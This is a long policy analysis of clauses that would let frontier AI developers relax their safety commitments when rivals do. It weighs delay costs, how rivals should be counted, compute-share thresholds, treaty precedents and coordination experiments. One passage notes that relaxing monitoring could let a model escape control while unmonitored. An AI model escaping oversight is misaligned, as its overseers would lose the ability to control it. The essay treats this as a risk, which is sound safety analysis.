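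A developer loses more ground to waiting periods. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new frontier model may help with research on its successors. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay that automation by 3.5 to 5 months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which progress from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. Compared with those 18 months, the 14-day wait slows progress by about 5% and the 60-to-90-day wait by roughly a fifth. By this rough comparison, the 5% and 20% in the waiting-time example are plausible for one demanding measure.

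Safeguards that use computing power, such as OpenAI's continuous monitoring, slow research by a smaller proportion than the share of computing they use. In Gan's model, halving the computing used for research delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by only 4.1 months, because total computing keeps growing and extra research computing brings diminishing returns. By the same formula, cutting research computing by a fifth delays the end by about 1.3 months.

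### How long leads last

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical lag at about four months.

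Given these gaps, a leading developer that lost 1.5 months would still be ahead of Kimi, while one that lost six months would be well behind Kimi and about level with Ergo. The true margins may be wider because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Each month lost may also matter more than it used to. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

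A leader loses much less ground when the rival that lapses is far behind. If a rival 177 days behind dropped its safeguards and matched the pace the leader could reach without its own, it would need about 29 months to catch a leader slowed 20% by safeguards, and almost ten years to catch one slowed by 5%. A sensible trigger for relaxing safeguards would therefore depend partly on which rival lapses. Misuse filters are different, because a rival months behind can still release a dangerous unfiltered model.

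A leader that stops completely still stays ahead of a weaker follower for some time. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In one variant of a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind needs 9.1 months to catch a leader that has paused. Such a gap would probably close faster between two American companies with similar resources.

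It is unclear how much a lost lead matters commercially. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If one of three evenly matched laboratories fell six months behind a single rival, its chance of winning the market would drop from 33% to 28%. That effect is far milder than that of the first lapse in the six-developer race. But Gan chose the 2.5 multiplier so that the model's laboratories would spend half their computing on research, rather than estimating it from market data.

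### What relaxing would win back

If a developer falls six months behind a rival that has dropped its safeguards, then drops its own and works as fast as the rival, it stays six months behind. Relaxing at that point only keeps the gap from growing, so the developer has to relax early to avoid the loss. This is an argument for requiring only a few rivals to lapse first. It also means that a developer that waits for many may find its clause of little use by the time it applies.

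A developer that relaxes its safeguards early gains no ground on rivals that respond by relaxing theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about countries, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look.

Some safeguards protect a developer's lead. If a developer saves money on security, the rival it is trying to outrun could steal its model weights. The AI Futures Project also points out that when American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less capable models to distil (to train their own models on) and less advanced algorithms to steal. A leader that speeds up therefore also speeds up its followers.

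A developer that keeps its safeguards while it waits may recover some ground, because the rival that relaxed its own may suffer a setback. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers that ignore safety avoid its cost and move faster, but risk a setback of their own that becomes more likely the more often they cut corners. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern, since it began using extra computing power for monitoring after the Hugging Face breach.

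### Losses that cannot be reversed

A developer should be least willing to wait when it can't regain the ground it loses. At present, followers do catch up, and open models have repeatedly come within a few months of the best closed ones. A company that falls a few months behind can therefore hope to recover if it still has money and staff. Recovery is less certain for a company with heavy computing debts, since it won't be able to catch up if it can't pay for its chips.

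The damage from relaxing safeguards is often harder to undo than the loss of ground from waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time, while a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is high enough, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. It does not need to resume as soon as a rival behind it races, because its decision depends on how close that rival has come.

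Lost ground may become permanent once AI does most of the research. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gains in an 18-month takeoff come in about the last three months. A three-month lag would mean little at the start, but near the end it would put a developer behind by half of the total advance. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, so a developer that kept its safeguards would have the most to lose by waiting when relaxing them was most dangerous. The AI Futures Project likewise considers slowing down most valuable late in this process, and warns that regulators cannot assess such risks after the fact when a single failure would be irreversible.

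The number of rivals that should lapse before a developer relaxes a safeguard may depend on the safeguard. A developer can shorten a testing period this year and lengthen it again next year, so shortening it after only one or two rivals lapse is less risky. Relaxing security or monitoring is riskier because the developer cannot recover stolen weights or regain control of a model that escaped while unmonitored. Either would be a much greater loss than falling a few months behind.

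## Which rivals should count, and should they be counted by number or by compute?

A developer that waits loses much more ground to a strong rival than to a weak one, so a clause has to specify which rivals count as well as how many must lapse. The list of rivals alone can determine the result. Suppose a clause lets a developer relax its safeguards once two listed rivals lack comparable ones, and two companies on the list have never had any. The developer can relax its safeguards on the day it adopts the clause, although no company has changed its conduct. If the drafters leave those two companies off the list, the same wording requires the developer to keep its safeguards until two others fall short.

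### Which developers have published safeguards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR's separate index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

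Three of those six are Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a risk management framework with Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to assess the risks of current models.

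The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. It found no published safety framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but no procedure for deciding about release once a danger threshold is crossed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cited their competitors.

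If OpenAI had a clause that counted the other eight companies in the index, the number that already qualified as lapsed in June would depend on the test for a lapse.

| Test | Rivals that already count |
|---|---|
| Has no full published framework | 4 (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai) |
| Has no full framework, or has one that does not govern releases | 5 (the same four and xAI) |
| Has weakened an earlier pledge to pause | 3 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) |
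| Weakens its safeguards after the clause takes effect | 0 |

Under either of the first two tests, even a clause that required four lapses would have released OpenAI immediately.

A published framework is only a rough sign of real safeguards. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, appears neither in the index nor among METR's twelve. Yet its Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of language models, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In October, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Users can download and modify these models, so a filter on Moonshot's website would not restrain people running their own copies. Weakening the model is one of the few safeguards that remain in downloaded copies,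 although further training may undo it. Moonshot would therefore count as unprotected under a clause that required filters, but might not under one that compared how dangerous the models remain.

Governments may also impose safeguards that no company has promised. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese approach in which companies could freely release basic capabilities, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. A company that kept a dangerous model in China under such a rule would be safer than its lack of a safety framework suggests.

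### A rival's state or its change from a baseline

A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards can count rivals that lack comparable safeguards now, or rivals that have fallen below a baseline declared earlier. The first approach suits misuse filters, because an unfiltered model helps a would-be poisoner whether or not its maker once promised a filter. But it can release the developer from its promise because of rivals that it knew lacked safeguards when it made the promise, in which case the promise never restrained it.

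If the concern is competition, counting the rivals that relax their safeguards makes more sense than counting all the rivals that lack them. A developer choosing its safeguards today already knows that some rivals have none, so it is worse off than it expected only if more rivals join them. The threat to relax is also more likely to influence a company that still has safeguards.

A company that has never promised anything also cannot fall below its baseline. A newcomer could therefore release a dangerous, unprotected model without the release counting as a lapse, even though a careful company would be counted for trimming one of its many safeguards.

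Drafters also have to choose a date for the baseline. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to the current version 3.4. Anthropic has lapsed if the baseline is the May 2025 version, because it later dropped its commitment to pause, but it has not obviously lapsed if the baseline is version 3.0. The baseline therefore has to be a specific dated version, and preferably particular measures within it.

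The clause could combine the two approaches. It would record each listed rival's safeguards on a stated date and count any rival that later dropped one. It would also count any company, listed or not, that released a model above a stated level of danger after that date without comparable safeguards. DeepSeek's lack of a framework would then not matter until DeepSeek released such a model.

That may not take long, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If everyone expects two companies to reach the dangerous level without safeguards, a two-rival trigger only postpones the holder's release until they arrive. If *u* rivals will predictably go without safeguards, a threshold of *r* works like a threshold of *r* − *u* for the remaining rivals. With two such companies, a clause that requires three lapses needs only one more. Drafters need to either leave those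 *u* companies out of the count or raise *r* by *u*.

A developer also has to define "comparable" safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. Almost every rival would fall short of a standard that required the best practice on every point, while about half would by definition meet one set at the median. A short list of required measures would leave less room for dispute than either standard.

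The wording of this standard can matter more than the number of rivals it requires. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's old escape clause changed. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only where AI would help in defence. The second applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Both versions required only one rival, but almost none of the companies that qualified under the second would have qualified under the first.

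A developer that writes its own list of rivals has an incentive to include companies it expects to misbehave. It could instead use a legal definition, such as California's definition of a large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats which companies such a law should cover as one of the main choices still facing California. The state's definition requires more than $500 million in revenue. That threshold suits a rival clause if the concern is lost market share, but it works poorly for misuse filters, because a company with little revenue can give a dangerous model away.

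### Weighing rivals by their compute

Even a well-chosen list counts every rival on it equally, whereas a trigger based on share of compute gives larger rivals more weight. Suppose six developers have the following shares of frontier compute, and C is the one with the clause.

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 5% |

C's five rivals hold 80% of the compute between them. If C may relax its safeguards once the lapsed rivals hold at least 40%, the smallest sets of rivals whose lapse would allow it are AB, AD, AEF, BDE and BDF. Every set includes A or B because D, E and F together hold only 25%, so C must keep its safeguards even if all three lapse. A's lapse alone isn't enough either, even though A is the largest developer.

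If the threshold is 25%, a lapse by either of the largest developers, A or B, is enough to meet it, but it takes three lapses among the other developers, such as D, E and F.

The likelihood of release changes accordingly. Assume again that each rival has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in a year.

| Share that must lapse | Smallest sets that release C | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A, B, DEF | 19% |
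| 40% | AB, AD, AEF, BDE, BDF | 2.2% |
| 50% | AB, ADE, BDEF | 1.1% |

By comparison, the chance was 41% for a single-lapse trigger, 8.1% for two lapses and 0.9% for three. The chance for the 40% threshold therefore falls between those for two and three lapses. All these figures would change if one lapse led to another or if lapses had a common cause.

A rival's influence on the outcome can differ from its share of compute. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting the combinations in which one member changes the outcome. For each rival, we list the 16 possible combinations of the other four and count those that fall short of 40% without it but reach 40% with it. A is decisive in 10 combinations, B and D in 6 each, and E and F in 2 each. Dividing by the total of 26 gives A 38% of the power, B and D 23% each, and E and F 8% each. D has the same power as B with less than half the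 compute because, at a 40% threshold, D's 12% is decisive as often as B's larger share.

A fixed share also makes the clause harder to use for developers with more compute. A's rivals hold 70% of frontier compute, so rivals with 57% of that compute must lapse to reach the 40% threshold. F's rivals hold 95%, so rivals with only 42% of that compute must lapse. With the same 10% chance for each rival, A's clause would release it in 1.3% of years and F's in 3.8%. A developer with more than 60% of frontier compute could never use the clause, because its rivals together would hold less than 40%.

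Drafters could remove much of this difference by measuring the share of rivals' compute instead of everyone's. But there is a case for keeping it, because the largest developer can usually wait longer and its own relaxation would probably add the most danger.

Measuring rivals by their share of compute also works better than counting them when companies merge or split. If E and F both lapse and then merge, the number of lapsed rivals falls from two to one. A developer with a two-rival trigger might then have to restore its safeguards, even though the danger is the same and the combined share is still 13%.

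A clause can also require both a number and a share. With thresholds of two rivals and 25%, C is released if A or B lapses along with any other rival, or if the small developers D, E and F all lapse. On the same assumptions, this happens in 6% of years.

### Treaties that count both parties and shares

Treaty drafters have long combined a count of countries with a measure of their size, though to decide when an agreement takes effect rather than when it releases members from their obligations. Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The first condition ensured broad support, and the second kept the treaty from starting without enough of the large emitters.

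The required share gave Russia great bargaining power. The United States, with 36.1% of the relevant emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Without Russia's 17.4%, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5%, too little to meet the requirement. The protocol had its 55 countries by May 2002 but could not take effect until Russia ratified it.

Russia won concessions while it held this position. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for managing its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin then said Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

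The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties and 55% of emissions to take effect, but it counted greenhouse gas emissions from the whole world. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the remaining countries, with 62%, could have brought the agreement into force without them. It took effect within a year. The percentage was the same as Kyoto's, but no single country could block the agreement because the total was spread over many more countries.

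Shipping conventions take effect once enough states have joined and those states hold a large enough share of the world's merchant tonnage. The main convention on safety at sea, of 1974, required 25 states with at least half the tonnage. The ballast water convention of 2004 required 30 states with 35%. It passed 35% only when Finland joined in September 2016, by which time it had 52 states. A ship's tonnage counts toward the state where it is registered, so Panama and Liberia have large shares even though the owners of their ships are mostly elsewhere.

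Copying one of these treaty rules into a safeguard clause can easily reverse its effect. Requiring both enough parties and a large enough share makes a treaty harder to start than requiring only enough parties. But if a developer promises to keep its safeguards while enough developers and a large enough share keep theirs, the added condition makes the promise easier to escape, because the promise ends when either condition fails.

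Suppose C promises to keep its safeguards as long as at least four of the six developers, with at least 55% of the compute, keep theirs. The promise ends if any three rivals lapse, or if just A and B do. If each rival has a 10% chance of lapsing in a given year, the promise ends in 1.6% of years. To make release harder, drafters have to say that C may relax only when both conditions have failed, which lowers the figure to 0.5%.

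The comparison with treaties is also limited because a country that has ratified a treaty usually bears few of its burdens before it takes effect, so the country loses little by waiting for others. A developer with a safeguard clause bears the burdens from the start, even while rivals relax their safeguards. Treaty entry thresholds also seldom govern what happens when parties later leave.

### Why countries accept a minimum

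Under a participation threshold, every country has a reason to leave the work to others, so it is not obvious why countries would agree to one. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2003), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model the choice in three stages. Countries first set the minimum number of members the treaty needs. Each then decides whether to sign, and finally all choose their policies. In equilibrium, countries set a minimum below their total number, and the number that sign equals that minimum.

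With the payoffs used earlier for six developers, an agreement that takes effect only when five join gives each member 2.5 and the outsider 5, whereas everyone gets 0 without an agreement. The outsider therefore also prefers this rule to having none. Carraro and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why countries that do not intend to sign a treaty often support its minimum number of members.

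People do not always accept such a bargain. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested a similar game in the laboratory. Participants cooperated very well when the best outcome required everyone to join, but when it required only some of them, they often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would free-ride.

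This suggests a problem with compute-share triggers. At a 40% threshold, D, E and F can all drop their safeguards without releasing A, B or C from theirs. The three large developers may still be better off keeping their safeguards than dropping them, but they may refuse to sign a clause that lets smaller rivals take their customers while they do. A trigger based on the number of rivals also allows some free riding, but it gives small companies no advance assurance that their lapses will hardly count.

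### Who holds frontier compute

A trigger based on compute share needs figures that the companies will accept. The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
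|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Suppose Anthropic had a clause with a 40% threshold, and these five were the only frontier developers. On the median figures, any two of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could release Anthropic from its safeguards by relaxing their own. SpaceXAI would have no influence, because adding its 10% to another rival's share would never bring the total past the threshold.

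But the estimates are uncertain enough to change which rivals' lapses would release Anthropic. If Google DeepMind's compute is at the bottom of its range and the other estimates are right, Google DeepMind and Meta together hold only 36%, and their lapses no longer release Anthropic. If it is at the top, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI together hold 45%, and their lapses alone can release Anthropic. Whether Anthropic is bound could therefore depend on disputed data about one company.

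The choice of total matters even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million H100 equivalents of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so the five developers together had about 38% of it. If the clause said "40% of the world's AI compute", all four of Anthropic's rivals could lapse without releasing Anthropic. The definition of frontier compute therefore has to name the developers whose compute makes up the total.

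### Owners and users

Compute is easier to trace by owner than by user, but counting it by owner gives weight to the wrong companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, it would therefore add almost nothing to the share of compute owned by rivals that have done so, whereas Google would add about a quarter of the world's compute, including chips it rents to Anthropic.

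The compute a developer uses is the better measure of what it can do, but leases can change that amount quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If we move that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table, SpaceXAI's share falls from 10% to 5% and Anthropic's rises from 19% to 24%. Anthropic's rivals would then have a smaller combined share and find the same 40% threshold harder to reach, so a developer could change its own trigger by signing a lease.

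Some compute is hard to assign to one developer. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not. Including or excluding it could change either company's figure by 10–25%. Google and Meta also use the same kinds of chips for advertising and recommendation systems, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many belong to their frontier laboratories.

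### Secrecy and growth

Only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 points to a lower ratio, with Anthropic's $6.8 billion equal to 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Still, companies bound by a compute-share trigger are unlikely to want to rely on one rival's estimate of another.

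Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures on its premises. If rivals did the same, an auditor could calculate each company's share of compute without publishing its total. It would still be hard to estimate the compute of developers that refused or that used smuggled chips.

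Any figure would also soon be out of date. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. If each company's compute grew at the same rate as its spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI about 16 months after the date of the estimates in the table.

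Drafters could freeze the shares on one date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions from 1990. This prevents arguments, but the shares go out of date. Russia's emissions had fallen by roughly a third by the time it ratified, but it kept the weight its Soviet-era industry had given it. AI shares can change as much in a year or two, so annual updates by an auditor would be safer. Each update should apply only to later lapses. Otherwise, a routine revision could release a developer from its safeguards when no rival had relaxed its own.

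The choice of unit can also change each developer's share of compute. The H100 equivalent compares chips by how many simple arithmetic operations they can perform in theory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this measure grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because of newer chips. A developer with many new chips would have a larger share if the clause measured that capacity instead.

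### Capable models from companies with little compute

Compute is a reasonable measure of how far a careless rival could pull ahead, because research and serving customers both depend on it, but it is a poor measure of how much harm one released model could do. A trigger based on Epoch AI's table of five developers would give Moonshot no weight, although its Kimi K3 was close to the best models available. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind the United States, and that open models are partly a response to this shortage.

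Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, and more than half of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the five leading laboratories. A clause on relaxing misuse filters should therefore count any company that releases a sufficiently dangerous model, whatever the size of its data centres. Weighting rivals by compute makes more sense for safeguards that mainly slow a developer down, such as long testing periods.

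Even there, the data are too imprecise to support exact percentages. A clause could instead divide rivals into large and small developers and require, for example, two lapses, at least one of them by a large developer. In the invented industry, with A and B as the large developers, this rule releases C in 5.9% of years, almost the same as the rule requiring two rivals and 25%. An auditor would only have to decide which companies were large, which is much easier than measuring every company's share to within a few percentage points. Companies near the boundary would still have reason to dispute their classification.

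## What happens in experiments when a group depends on its worst member, or on its middle one?

If a developer relaxes its safeguards as soon as one rival does, its safeguards depend on its least careful rival, whereas if it waits for three of its five rivals, they depend on the middle one. Since about 1990, economists have compared similar rules in the laboratory by paying each person in a group according to the group's lowest choice or its middle choice.

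### The rules and the pay

The first of these experiments is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. After each round, they learned the lowest number anyone had chosen. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, treats the number as a player's effort on a joint project. In dollars, each player earned

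0.2 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.1 × (own number) + 0.6.

For three of the seven choices, this gives the following pay per round.

| Own choice | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7. But once the whole group has settled on any number, 7 or lower, no player can gain by being the only one to switch, and going above the lowest number only wastes effort. Choosing 7 is also risky, since one careless person in the group can cut a player's pay from $1.30 to $0.10.

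The same three economists varied the rule in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*. Groups had nine members, and pay depended on the median, which is the fifth-lowest of nine choices. In the main version, each player earned

0.1 × (median) − 0.05 × (median − own number)² + 0.6.

| Own choice | Median is 7 | Median is 4 | Median is 1 |
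|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.55 | −$1.10 |
| 4 | $0.85 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.55 | $0.70 |

In the median game, as in the minimum game, the best outcome is for everyone to choose 7, but each player now wants to match the group's median. If eight players choose 7, the ninth cannot reduce the others' pay. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares the two games to faculty meetings that cannot start without a quorum. The quorum is half the faculty in the median game and everyone in the minimum game, where people who expect a single latecomer will come late themselves.

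### Collapse and persistence

In the large groups that played the minimum game, choices fell quickly. In the first round, 2% of the players chose 1 and 31% chose 7. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1, and 1 was the most common choice in every group.

The experimenters then made effort free for five rounds, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. By the fifth round, 96% of the players chose 7. When the original costs returned, effort fell again, even though the players had just seen nearly everyone cooperate. Within five rounds, 84% of them were choosing 1.

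In the median game, groups instead settled on the first round's median, usually within five to ten rounds, so their choices neither collapsed nor improved. In the main version, only 15% of players started at 7, and all six groups ended up below the best outcome.

If an industry behaved the same way, a tolerant rule would preserve its existing level of safeguards, whether high or low. But the first-round median may not have caused all of this persistence. The economist Al-Ubaydli points out that a group of cautious people may choose cautiously in every round, whatever happened in the first.

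### Small groups

There are few frontier developers, and smaller groups do much better in the minimum game. After the second collapse, some of the same students played in pairs with the original costs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, while the choices of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. Having few players was therefore not enough to bring choices up to 7. A player who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason to choose 7 and wait for the other to follow.

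Six players find it considerably harder to coordinate than two. Di Girolamo (2015) confirmed that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six in a ten-round minimum game. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of these experiments, lists several studies that reproduced the original collapse with groups of between 6 and 14. An industry of six developers is therefore at the lower end of the group sizes in which economists have seen this collapse.

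Part of the reason is arithmetic. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) gives the example of a player who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to choose 7. The chance that all the others choose 7 is 80% with one partner, but only 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven who decide independently.

The same arithmetic shows how much a more tolerant rule could help a group of six. In Crawford's two-choice version of the minimum game, high effort pays 2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while low effort always pays 1. High effort is therefore worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed. Suppose a player has five partners and success depends on how many of them choose low effort.

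| Low choices that spoil the result | Chance of success if each partner is 80% reliable | Reliability needed for high effort to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 87% |
| 2 | 74% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |

When partners are 80% reliable, a sensible player cooperates under the other two rules but not under the strictest. Strict rules can therefore fail even when everyone wants the best outcome, because each person doubts that all the others will cooperate.

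### Changing only the number

The two original games differ in more than whose choice counts, so they don't test this idea cleanly. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the penalty for missing the target grows in proportion to the distance in the minimum game but with the square of the distance in the median game, where players can even lose money. The median game's harsher penalties may have offset some of the benefit of its more forgiving rule. The penalties clearly affected players' first choices. In a version of the median game that paid nothing for any miss, 52% of players started at 7, compared with 15% in the main version.

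Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007), in *Evidence on learning in coordination games*, removed this problem by keeping the payoff function the same and changing only the size of the group and whose choice counted. In an earlier version, according to Devetag and Ortmann, groups had five or seven members, and the second- or fourth-lowest choice counted. Both changes affected what players did in the first round, before they had any experience, but whose choice counted had a larger effect than group size.

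Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment comes closest to testing how many rivals should have to lapse before a developer relaxes its safeguards. It used groups of eight and a single pay table. Depending on the rule, each player tried to match the lowest of the other seven choices, the second-lowest, or another rank up to the sixth-lowest. The fourth-lowest choice can fall to 1 only if four people choose 1, so the rank being matched corresponds to the number of lapses required. Three groups played under each of the six rules, and each group kept the same rule for all 42 rounds.

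The groups that had to match the fourth-, fifth- or sixth-lowest choice all converged on 7. Choices in the other nine groups, which played under the three strictest rules, rose only weakly. The average across all 18 groups was 5.16 by the end, so those nine must have averaged about 3.3, close to the choice that pays the most in the worst case, which is 3.

These results support a two-lapse trigger less strongly than the calculation for independent lapses does. If lapses are independent, most of the improvement comes from ignoring the first low choice. In the experiments, however, groups reliably reached the best outcome only when a low result required four of the seven other members, a majority, to choose low. For a developer with five rivals, a majority is three. Three groups per rule is a small sample, though, and a group of eight is harder to coordinate than a group of six.

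In another part of the experiment, the rule changed from round to round. Players still chose higher numbers under the more forgiving rules, but they treated experience with very different rules much like experience with similar ones. By the end, their average choice was 4.12, about one point lower than in the groups with a fixed rule. This is a reason for developers to leave a threshold alone once they have set it. If a company changes its threshold every time it revises its policy, its rivals may draw the wrong lessons from how it behaved under the previous threshold.

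### People who cooperate if others do

In the games described so far, every player wants to match the others. A developer may instead want to rely on the others' safeguards while relaxing its own. Economists study this temptation with public-goods games, which have the same structure as the earlier example of six developers.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave 44 students in Zurich 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four. Each token contributed to a joint project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The game lasted one round, so nobody could cooperate merely to encourage cooperation later.

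| Type | Students | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Gave more when others gave more |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Gave nothing, whatever others gave |
| "Hump-shaped" contributors | 6 (14%) | Roughly matched others up to about half the tokens, then gave less |
| Others | 3 (7%) | Followed no clear pattern, or always gave one token |

Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others. Only four matched the average exactly, and only about 12% of the group's answers were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected contributions to spiral downwards in a repeated game, as they do in most experiments. Each player gives slightly less than the average, which lowers it, and free riders speed up the decline.

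If a developer's five rivals came from the same pool as these students, there would be an 83% chance that at least one was a free rider, a 46% chance of at least two, and a 16% chance of at least three. A developer that relaxed its safeguards after a single lapse would then usually be reacting to a rival that was never going to cooperate. These estimates rest on one small sample, and some people who free-ride in a single round will cooperate when they have later rounds to protect.

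The students also cut their contributions only partly in response to a lapse. If two of the other three gave all 20 tokens and the third gave nothing, a student who exactly matched their average would give about 13. A clause could similarly let a developer relax its safeguards only partly after a rival's first lapse.

People seem to follow different players depending on the rules of the game. In *Reciprocity, Matching and Conditional Cooperation in Two Public Goods Games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer (2005) found that players matched the contributions of others in an ordinary public-goods game, but matched the lowest contribution in a weakest-link version. If companies behave similarly, a clause that depends on the worst developer could lead all developers to match that developer, including those that would otherwise have followed the average.

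### Seeing only the lowest contribution

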